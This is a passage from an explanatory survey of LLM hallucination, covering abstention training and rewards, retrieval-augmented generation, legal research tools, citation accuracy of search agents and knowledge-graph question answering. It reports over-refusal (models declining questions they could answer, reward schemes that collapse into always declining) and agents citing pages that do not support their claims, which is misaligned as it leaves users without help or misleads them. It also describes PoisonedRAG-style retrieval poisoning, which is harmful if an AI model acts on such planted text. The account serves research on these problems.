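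The problem persists in models newer than those of 2025. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and again found them worse at abstaining than ordinary assistants. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about features added to the game Minecraft after the models were trained. Thirteen of the models let users switch reasoning on or off. Without access to documents, switching it on significantly reduced abstention in eight of them, by 14 points on average, and significantly increased it in none.

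Most of the lost abstentions became denials that the thing existed. In a run with search, for example, Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so gave 0 armour points, but it exists and gives 4. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure because the model cannot know that nobody has added the item. A more lenient rule that accepts denials as abstentions changes the finding about reasoning. Reasoning may therefore make models more likely to reach a definite conclusion, right or wrong, and not specifically more likely to invent an answer.

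Some evidence suggests that models can still detect the problem after this training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that probes could still detect from a reasoning model's hidden state that a premise was missing, and that only ten steps of self-distillation restored abstention. If that holds more widely, the training damages how a model uses the information, which is much easier to repair than missing knowledge.

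### Teaching with examples of declining

The most direct remedy is to show a model examples of declining, chosen according to what that model knows. Developers ask it many questions, keep the answers it gets right, replace the wrong ones with an admission of ignorance, and fine-tune it on the result. A method called R-Tuning works on this principle. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes it as training a model to answer the questions it is confident about and refuse the others.

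The hard part is making the lesson apply to new questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates two kinds of wrong answer. In one, the answer has little connection to the subject, as if the model had picked a gene at random. In the other, the model recalls something strongly associated with the subject but wrong. For example, it might blame alkaptonuria on HPD, a gene in the same chemical pathway.

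The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unconnected errors and to keep answering 1,000 others. It then declined 82% of new questions that produced unconnected errors, but only 28% of those that produced associated errors. Training on associated errors instead hardly helped, since the model then declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. Inside the network, recalling a wrong association looks much like recalling a fact, which may also be why models repeat some errors so consistently.

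A model may also learn to decline only when the prompt includes an instruction to do so. For *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model never declined. They recommend that developers put such an instruction in the *system prompt*, the standing text a chatbot receives before the user's question. In tests on AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more needless refusals. Adding one takes almost no effort, though the benchmark's creators doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

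### Changing the reward

Reinforcement learning can also teach models to abstain if it sometimes rewards them for declining. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and, on these, rewarded only "I don't know". A language model had created the unanswerable problems by removing a key detail or making it vague. After training, three of the four models declined 79–85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 0–8%. The fourth, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, declined 4%.

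The same three models also declined 70–99% of the questions in SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no answer (one asks where all aliens are located), so the training seemed to carry over from mathematics to general knowledge. But this result doesn't show that the models could tell which factual questions they could answer. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except maths would have done just as well on SelfAware, and the tests of answerable questions wouldn't have revealed this because they were all mathematical. Accuracy in mathematics fell modestly, by 0–5 points on most tests and by 3–10 on one set of 40 competition problems.

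Another gap in this method is that guessing is still the best policy when a problem has an answer but the model cannot find it, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both receive no reward. The model learns to recognise faulty questions, which is different from recognising when it doesn't know the answer.

Three-way rewards close that gap by giving, for example, +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. The penalty for an error is therefore L = 1, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstention directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

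A fixed reward for declining can teach a model to decline every question. Early in training, the model may be wrong more often than right, so declining looks better than answering almost everywhere. *KARL* (2026) describes how this becomes permanent. The training method compares several replies to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Once every reply is "I don't know", they all get the same reward, so the model has no better reply to learn from.

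Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how large the reward for declining can be before a model stops answering. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on school maths and gave it a fixed reward for "I don't know". Before this training, 70% of its answers were right. Their simplest theory predicts that the model will keep answering as long as the reward for declining is less than 70% of the reward for a correct answer. The model never gave up answering in runs below this threshold. When the reward for declining was clearly above it, the model ended up answering no more than a fifth of the problems.

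This is the threshold t again, but applied to the model's overall accuracy. If declining earns 75% of the reward for a correct answer, a model that is right 70% of the time overall should still answer the easy problems, where it may be right nearly every time, and decline only the hard ones. Instead, models tended to answer nearly everything or decline nearly everything, depending on whether their overall accuracy was above or below the threshold. A model that starts just below it can sometimes recover by getting better at the task during training.

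Newer methods try to avoid this by adjusting the reward for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, and gives a larger reward for declining when the model's estimated chance of success on that question is low. It also reduces this reward if the model starts declining too often, because declining takes much less work than a long search. *TIAR* (2026) similarly adapts the reward to the question's difficulty.

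Another possibility is to reward honest confidence and leave the decision about when to decline until later. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in 2025. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². At a 60% chance, for example, a model that states 60% can expect 0.36, while one that claims certainty can expect only 0.20. And because p² rises with p, the model still does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

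A developer can then set the threshold for each use, whereas a three-way reward fixes the penalty during training. A quiz app might show every answer, while a medical service might hide answers with confidence below 90%. However, a model can learn to be well calibrated on its training questions and remain overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

### How many correct answers does caution cost?

A model is *over-refusing* when it declines questions it could have answered correctly. To detect this, a test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. The test in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), for instance, uses equal numbers of each. It measures what share of the unanswerable questions a model refuses and what share of its refusals were justified.

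Models can refuse far too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports that on one factual task in the HalluLens benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

Thakur and colleagues tested three small models that their developers had fine-tuned to abstain, giving each one documents from a single search. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, declined to answer 89% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 36% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. All three declined questions that other models answered correctly, and none was clearly better at combining caution with helpfulness than the best models without such training.

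One of the three was Abstain-R1, whose training rewards it for declining and for saying what information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that the model kept its strong performance on answerable questions. Its results on the Minecraft test were less favourable, perhaps because the questions are unlike those it was trained on. Thakur and colleagues also had to use a different prompt format for Abstain-R1 than for its base model, so the comparison between the two is less exact.

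So these methods mostly made small models more reluctant to answer, without making them much better at choosing when to answer. Large commercial models have done better. On AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but declined much more often. The later Gemini 4 Argon declined even more often, with slightly lower accuracy. It isn't clear from the scores how Google achieved this, but they show that a model can stop making most of its guesses and lose only a few correct answers.

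## When does retrieving documents help, and when does it fail?

A model that declines to answer avoids an error, but the user still lacks the information. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply it, but only if the search finds a document that contains the missing fact and the model reports that fact correctly.

### From question to cited answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). When someone asks which gene causes alkaptonuria, for example, a typical system now works as follows.

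1. A program splits its documents into passages, often of a few hundred words each, because a whole textbook would be too long to insert.
2. A separate network turns each passage into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The same network embeds the question, and the program searches for the passages with the closest embeddings.
4. A slower model reads the question together with each of the closest passages, perhaps fifty of them, and ranks them by how well they seem to answer it.
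5. The program inserts the top few passages into the language model's input, with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
6. The model writes its answer.
7. The model cites its sources, for example by ending a sentence with the number of a passage, which the program turns into a link.

A common measure of closeness in step 3 is the cosine similarity between the question's embedding q and a passage's embedding d:

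cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + q₃d₃ + …) / (|q| × |d|)

Here |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as arrows in space. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the question's embedding is (3, 4) and that of a passage on alkaptonuria is (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The question's similarity to a passage on gardening at (−4, 3) is 0.

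Each step can fail. Splitting a document may separate the sentence "Variants in this gene cause the disease" from the one that names the gene. The genes HGD and HPD occur in similar contexts, so passages about them may have similar embeddings, which is why many systems also search for exact words. Having the right passage in the input makes the token "HGD" more likely, but the model's weights still affect every choice of token, so the answer can depart from the passage. The model also generates the citations, so it can cite a passage that does not support the sentence.

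The main advantage of retrieval is that developers can update the documents without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues showed this with questions about world leadership positions that changed hands between 2016 and 2018. Their system answered about 70% correctly when it used a copy of Wikipedia from the year in question, and at most 12% when it used the copy from the other year.

That system searched once per question. In a *search agent*, the model writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or open a page. This helps when one search depends on the result of another. To find where the discoverer of a disease was born, for example, the agent can first find the discoverer's name and then search for the birthplace. But if it picks the wrong name, every later search will be about the wrong person. *Deep-research agents* repeat this process many times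 and then write a long report with citations.

### How much does web search reduce hallucination?

Models usually score much better on short factual questions when they can search. Google's FACTS benchmark, for example, tests recall and search separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on recall and 73.2% on search, while GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%. The two tests use different questions, so the gaps do not measure exactly what search adds. On a third test, which measures grounding, these two models and Gemini 3 Pro all scored between 62% and 70%.

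*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models with and without search on questions that need long answers. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions are based on papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half on papers with 5 to 30. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so the model under test answers three times. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

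A grading program, which also relies on language models, extracts the cited claims from each answer and samples up to five. For each claim, it searches the web in up to five rounds and opens the full text of the most useful sources, including PDFs. It counts the claim as a hallucination if the cited work doesn't exist as described or doesn't fully support the claim. In one example, a model described the SimpleQA test as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The reference was correct, but the SimpleQA paper says the test's answers should not change over time.

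Code rarely comes with citations, so the grader instead checks whether an answer installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. One such error counts against the whole answer, so the coding figures are shares of answers, while the other figures are shares of claims.

The table shows hallucination rates without search and then with it.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
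|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search helped a great deal in research and medicine, but it did not help GPT-5.2-thinking in law or Opus in coding. Their rates rose slightly with search, by little enough to be chance. In law, changing GPT-5.2's reasoning effort made a bigger difference than adding search. Its rate without search was 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. So there is little reason to think that search made either model worse.

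These rates are also much higher than most users would see, because Fan and colleagues chose subjects with many obscure details and counted partly supported claims as hallucinations. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

To check the grader, two postgraduates spent about ten hours judging just over 120 claims about research papers. The grader's judgments matched theirs on 97% of references and 88% of content judgments. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of content judgments. A difference of a few points between models on content is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

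### Real papers, wrong contents

Search is much better at preventing reference failures than content failures. The next table shows this for the research questions, again without and with search. A claim can fail in both ways, so the last column shows only the share of claims that cite a real work correctly but go beyond what it supports, calculated by subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims.

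| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% | ~47% → ~46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% | ~45% → ~23% |

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking nearly stopped citing papers that do not exist or giving incorrect references to real ones. The share of all its claims that misreported a real paper fell only slightly. But it cited many more papers correctly, so among claims with a correct reference, the share that the source did not support fell from about 66% to 49%.

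Fan and colleagues suggest that the problem is lack of access to the full text. A paper's title appears in many places online, but its details may appear only in the paper itself, often a PDF that the models could not open from a search result. A model that has seen only the title and abstract may then fill in the details from its weights. Claude cited encyclopaedic sources more often, while GPT cited more research papers. Claude's lower failure rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, and a specialist might still prefer the research paper.

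Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next, because the model's input for each new answer includes its earlier ones. When answering the research questions without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them later. Opus repeated 10 of its 256. Hallucination rates generally rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, but they fell in coding, perhaps because the follow-up questions there were narrower.

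Fan and colleagues also tested whether models hallucinate more often about obscure things or invented ones. They wrote 350 short questions, some about real but little-known works and others about things that do not exist. One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a painting by Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents the nonexistent "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". Models hallucinated more often when the work was real and declined to answer more often when it was invented.

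Their explanation is that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right, while an invented work leaves none. This fits the experiments on known-entity features, in which a familiar name seemed to switch off a model's default of declining to answer. It also suggests that search is most valuable for obscure real things, because models guess about them most readily and, unlike invented things, they have documents that a search can find.

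### When the passages do not contain the answer

A search nearly always returns something, even when no document has the answer. The model then has to detect that the passages are about the right subject but do not answer the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates this problem from other failures of RAG. It calls the context *sufficient* if someone could use it to construct a plausible and definite answer to the question. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A reader may need to combine several facts from the context, but must not have to supply a missing link between them.

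Context can be sufficient even if it is false. A passage that wrongly attributed alkaptonuria to HPD would be sufficient, because it gives a definite answer. The definition is useful in practice because a program can apply it without knowing the correct answer. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

Joren and colleagues used it to label questions from three public test sets. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55% of the questions came with insufficient context. The researchers then compared how often three leading models of 2024 declined to answer with and without the passages.

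| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of this fall is intended, since the passages RAG supplies let the models answer more questions correctly. But the models also answered many questions incorrectly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suspect that any context makes a model more confident. If so, adding documents can undo some of the caution a model learned in post-training.

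The models also made errors when the context contained enough information to answer the question, so better search would not fix everything. In some cases, they failed to combine the facts or made an arithmetic mistake. In others, the source disagreed with the test's reference answer, so an answer that followed the source counted as wrong.

If the program declined whenever the context was insufficient, it would lose many correct answers, because the models got 35–62% of such questions right. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, or had an even chance of guessing it because the question was yes-or-no. Sometimes the passages supplied one missing fact and the model's training supplied the other. For example, a passage might list the actresses in a film, and the model might have learned in training which of them played a certain role in a television series.

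Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical model uses both to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, and the developer chooses how much risk to accept. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to about 10 percentage points over using confidence alone. The gains varied, and the open model Gemma 27B showed none on Musique. The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples of "I don't know", but these models still hallucinated more often than they declined to answer.

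### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A retrieved passage may contradict the answer a model has stored. Always preferring one over the other would cause errors, because the model should follow the passage if a country has a new president, but not if the passage is a forgery.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested whether models rely on their memory or on a supplied passage when the two conflict. They first asked a model a question to find out what it had stored, then gave it a passage that supported a different answer. If they made the passage by replacing a name in an existing text, the model often kept its own answer. If another language model wrote a coherent passage supporting the false answer, the model usually accepted it. When they supplied passages on both sides, models tended to favour the one that agreed with their memory.

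How convincing a passage sounds can influence a model more than whether it is true. This is a weakness on the open web, where anyone can use a language model to write a fluent but false page. The tendency to favour agreement is also a problem when information changes. If a search returns three old pages and one new one about a changed drug dose, the old dose matches both most of the pages and the model's memory.

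### Irrelevant and false pages

A passage can also do harm without contradicting anything. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) added different kinds of unhelpful passages to the one that held the answer. Highly ranked search results that did not contain the answer made models less accurate. Random passages on other subjects did much less harm and sometimes improved accuracy. For the alkaptonuria question, a page about a similar metabolic disease and its gene is therefore more harmful than a page about football. The search is also much more likely to return it, because its embedding is closer to the question's.

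Deliberately false pages are worse. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) wrote false passages designed to come up in a search for a particular question and support a chosen wrong answer. Adding five of them to a collection of millions of texts made the system give that answer about 90% of the time. The attacker needs to know the question in advance, and the experiment used older models and a simple search. But adding more good documents is a weak defence, because the false passages are written to match the question better than ordinary text does.

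### When is a search unnecessary?

If a model can already answer a question correctly, retrieving documents can only confirm that answer or lead to a wrong one. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, which introduced PopQA, a test of 14,000 questions about people, places and works. They measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views.

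Adding one retrieved passage corrected the answers of a version of GPT-3 on 17% of the questions but made its answers wrong on another 10% that it had got right without help, a net gain of only about 7 points. The top passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected an answer, but in only 14% of the cases where it made one wrong.

The corrections were mostly for obscure subjects, so Mallen and colleagues tried searching only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold. This raised accuracy to about 46%, about 5 points higher than searching every time, and also reduced costs.

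Those numbers are out of date because today's models have stored far more knowledge. Many chatbots now let the model decide when to search. But when a model is confident in a wrong answer, nothing internal prompts it to check. For questions where errors would be serious, a developer can avoid this problem by making the program search every time, though this will make some correct answers wrong.

### Legal research tools

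Law seems well suited to retrieval because publishers have large, carefully edited collections of cases and lawyers need a citation for every claim. By 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling AI research assistants based on these collections, and some of the marketing promised hallucination-free citations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of the products in 2024 with about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no access to the collections, hallucinated on 43%.

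Retrieval therefore reduced errors but left far too many for lawyers to trust the tools without checking. A tool could also have a low error rate but give few useful answers. Ask Practical Law AI, which drew on a smaller collection of documents, gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60% of the questions.

The errors include several of the failures described above. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, although the Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022. The case's text closely matches the question, but an embedding cannot show that the case is no longer the law. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the same-sex marriage case, when she had joined the majority. Westlaw's tool attributed an invented statement to the federal bankruptcy rules.

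HalluHard partly updates this study, from which it takes most of its legal questions. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking hallucinated about a third of their cited legal claims. This share is not comparable with the figures for the 2024 products, because it is based on claims instead of whole answers, and the models searched the open web instead of a publisher's collection. But it shows that newer models with ordinary web search still make many errors on the same kind of question.

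### Do the citations of search agents hold up?

A deep-research agent can cite dozens of pages in one report, far more than most readers will open. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as such agents on questions from two public sets. A program extracted each cited sentence and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgments. The table shows some of the results.

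| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Links nearly always lead to a real page on the right topic, which makes the remaining errors hard to notice. Newer models were not consistently better at supporting their facts. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5.

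Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. The share of sentences with citations whose facts the cited page supported fell sharply.

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links still worked and the pages remained relevant, so the agents had not run out of good sources. Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up facts from different pages as their input gets longer. That is plausible, especially for GPT-5.4, which lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls.

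The grading method may exaggerate the fall, however. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not belong to. It also checks each citation separately, so if a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, both citations can fail because neither page supports the whole sentence. Agents that search more probably write more sentences like this. The results are good evidence that extra searching does not make citations more accurate, but weaker evidence that it makes the reports less true.

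*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports quite different figures from other tests in its survey of benchmarks. On DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 expert-level tasks from 2025, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks based on user requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

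Onweller and colleagues also took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, but none of the 14 models in their main comparison reached 78%. Question difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The rules for matching sentences to citations, and for how complete the support must be, probably explain much of it, so a "citation accuracy" figure means little without those rules.

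Anthropic's Citations feature, released in 2025, returns the exact position of the cited text in the source document, so a reader can go straight to it. This makes it much quicker to spot claims that go beyond the cited text, but the model can still make them.

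## What does grounding in a knowledge graph add?

Retrieving documents works best when a single passage contains the whole answer. If the answer depends on two facts from different documents, the search has to find both and the model has to connect them. In a knowledge graph, triples that share a subject or object are already connected, so a program can follow the links between them. The user can then check the triples it followed as short evidence for the answer.

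### A two-step question

Suppose someone asks which chromosome holds the gene that causes alkaptonuria. The answer follows from two triples: (HGD, causes, alkaptonuria) and (HGD, located on, chromosome 3). A typical system looks for them in five steps, each of which can go wrong.

1. **Link the names to nodes.** This step, called *entity linking*, matches "alkaptonuria" to the node for the disease. Ambiguous names cause errors. One public test set asks what George Wilson does for a living, but as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, the name fits a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in a comic strip, and several athletes.
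2. **Select a relation.** The system lists the relations attached to the node, such as symptoms, treatments and causes, and picks the one that fits the question. A vaguer relation such as "associated gene" could lead to HPD, which is on chromosome 12.
3. **Follow the path.** The chosen relation leads to HGD. There the system selects a second relation, "located on", and reaches chromosome 3. If the graph lacks either triple, the path breaks.
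4. **Pass the triples to the model.** A program writes the triples as text and adds them to the model's input. Many irrelevant triples can distract the model from the two that matter.
5. **Answer, with the path as evidence.** The model should answer "chromosome 3" and cite both triples. It can still misread them, or answer from its weights.

A simpler method gives the language model only the triples attached directly to the linked node. It fails here because chromosome 3 is two steps away. In tests reported in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026), this method scored near zero on some kinds of questions, while methods with explicit reasoning steps did far better.

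### Three ways to search a graph

Trying every path is impractical in a large graph. In Freebase, a general-knowledge graph that Google closed in 2016, the football club Inter Milan alone has 199 relations (Terrenzi and Ayvaz, *Delegate or Pay*, 2026). Three well-known designs narrow the search in different ways.

GNN-RAG (2025) does so before the language model reads anything. A program cuts out the part of the graph around the linked nodes, and a *graph neural network* scores each node in it as a possible answer. Such a network gives every node a list of numbers and updates the lists in rounds, using those of neighbouring nodes. Pirrò (2026), in *The Graph Language*, uses a standard version of the update:

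hᵢ′ = W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ Wᵣhⱼ / nᵢᵣ

hᵢ is the current list for node i, and hᵢ′ is the new one. For each relation r, the second term averages over the nᵢᵣ neighbours j that r links to node i. The W's are tables of weights that the network learns in training. Each relation has its own table, so "causes" and "located on" affect a node differently. After two rounds, information about alkaptonuria has reached the node for chromosome 3.

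GNN-RAG then takes the shortest paths from the question's nodes to the highest-scoring ones and gives them to the language model as text. The network needs training on questions with known answers. If it gives the right node a low score, the language model does not receive the path to it.

Think-on-Graph (ToG, 2024) lets the language model itself explore the graph, without extra training. The model reads the available relations, picks the most promising ones, reads the entities they lead to, and decides whether it has enough information to answer. To limit the reading, ToG keeps at most three relations and three entities at each step and goes at most three steps deep, so a poor choice can permanently discard the answer.

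Reasoning on Graphs (RoG, 2024) plans the path first. A fine-tuned model writes a sequence of relations that should lead to the answer, such as "caused by" and then "located on". A program finds every path in the graph that fits the plan, and the model answers from those paths. This takes fewer calls to the model than exploring the graph, but a plan can fail if it uses a relation that the graph lacks or names differently.

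### Results on the standard question sets

Most researchers have compared these methods on two sets of questions about Freebase. WebQSP has 1,639 test questions from real web searches, and each takes one or two steps to answer. CWQ has 3,531 harder ones, which a program made by adding conditions to WebQSP questions. Researchers usually measure the share of questions on which the system's answer matches a reference answer.

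RoG scored 85.7% on WebQSP with a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model. The table compares ToG's published results with newer ones that Terrenzi and Ayvaz report.

| Method | Language model | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToG, as published | GPT-4 | 82.6% | 67.6% |
| ToG, rerun in 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 71.8% | 54.7% |
| Search-on-Graph | GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.4% | 79.4% |
| Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent | GLM-5.3-Flash | 89.7% | 81.6% |
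| Search-on-Graph-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 91.7% | 88.7% |

The three middle rows are directly comparable because they use the same model, graph and questions. Search-on-Graph shows the model a table of all the facts about an entity, or only the names of its relations if there are more than 50 facts. The model reads about 64,000 tokens per CWQ question, compared with 9,000 for ToG. Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent gives most of this reading to a second, cheaper model that only chooses from lists, so the main model reads about 11,000 tokens. ToG therefore seems to score lower mainly because it discards so many options.

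The drop in ToG's own score since 2024 is harder to interpret. Terrenzi and Ayvaz ran every method with low reasoning effort and marked empty answers as wrong, whereas ToG's original scoring program counts them as matches.

All three methods received the correct nodes for the names in the question, so these scores exclude errors in entity linking. DecAF and ChatKBQA, two older systems that do their own linking, scored 82% and 83% on WebQSP after training on similar questions. Linking is therefore manageable on this set, although the comparison does not show how many errors it causes.

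The reference answers are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that only 52% of the WebQSP answers and 49% of the CWQ answers were correct. For example, the reference answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis was "2005". Other answers were outdated or incomplete, and some questions had no factual answer. A system can still score 90%, presumably because it searches the same graph that supplied many of the faulty answers. A high score therefore shows that a system is good at finding what Freebase contains, but some of that information is false.

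Faulty questions and reference answers also make systems look worse than they are. Terrenzi and Ayvaz inspected 50 of their agent's wrong answers on CWQ and attributed 26 to the question or the reference answer. One question asked for Charlie Hunnam's most recent film. The reference answer was *Pacific Rim*, but the agent had named the later *Crimson Peak*. Of the other 24 errors, eight came from failed tool calls, loops or exhausted budgets, and six came from a wrong relation or a missed path. In another six, the agent stopped early or ignored a condition.

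### The same model with and without the graph

To avoid these faults, Zhang and colleagues built a new test, KGQAGen-10k, from Wikidata, a large graph that volunteers maintain. GPT-4.1 wrote questions from small pieces of the graph, and a program confirmed each answer by running a formal query. In a sample of 300, 96% of the answers were correct. They then compared models answering from memory, models using a graph method, and models given exactly the triples that support the answer.

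| Model | From memory | With a graph method | With the supporting triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 27% (RoG) | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 60% (ToG) | 85% |

With the right triples, the small model did better than GPT-4o did with ToG. Finding the triples was therefore the main difficulty, and ToG gave GPT-4o less than a fifth of the gain that perfect retrieval would have. RoG's gain is larger, but some of it may come from fine-tuning. The last column is a best case because the model receives no irrelevant triples, and even there GPT-4o got 15% of the questions wrong.

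The earlier *Mindful-RAG* (2024) sorted one system's failures on WebQSP and attributed most of them to poor reasoning by the language model. But the model also chose the relations and triples in that system, so a "reasoning failure" could be a failure to find the right facts.

The benefit also depends on how much the model already knows. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, tested GPT-4o-mini with and without ToG on three sets of Wikidata questions. ToG raised its score only from 68% to 73% on questions from ordinary web searches, but from 16% to 42% on GTSQA, a set of harder questions that come with their supporting triples. Retrieving documents likewise helped most with obscure subjects.

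Sun and colleagues also checked whether the systems had retrieved the evidence for their answers. Plan-on-Graph, a method similar to ToG, answered 39.3% of the GTSQA questions correctly, but the correct answer appeared in its search results for only 35.7% of the questions. At least one in eleven of its correct answers therefore came from memory or a guess. ToG, by contrast, retrieved the correct answer for 51% of the questions but answered only 42% correctly.

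ToG retrieved 37% of the supporting triples. Some answers may have had other support in the graph, so this figure could overstate the problem. Still, a user who sees a path beside a correct answer can't assume that the path supports every step, or that the model used it.

Sun and colleagues tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a small model for correct answers and for each supporting triple the first time it was retrieved. Adding the retrieval reward raised the share of supporting triples the model retrieved on GTSQA from 51% to 59%, and its accuracy from 47% to 51%.

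### A benchmark on drugs and the brain

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) compared five models with and without graphs about drugs, genes, mental functions and brain regions. With a graph, the model wrote a formal query and a program ran it. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, first without the graph and then with it.

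| Model | One step (50 questions) | Several steps (70) | Higher-level reasoning (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92% → 95% | 80% → 88% | 78% → 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 88% → 90% | 68% → 72% | 65% → 70% |
| Llama 3 | 85% → 88% | 55% → 55% | 52% → 50% |
| Qwen | 83% → 86% | 54% → 54% | 50% → 48% |
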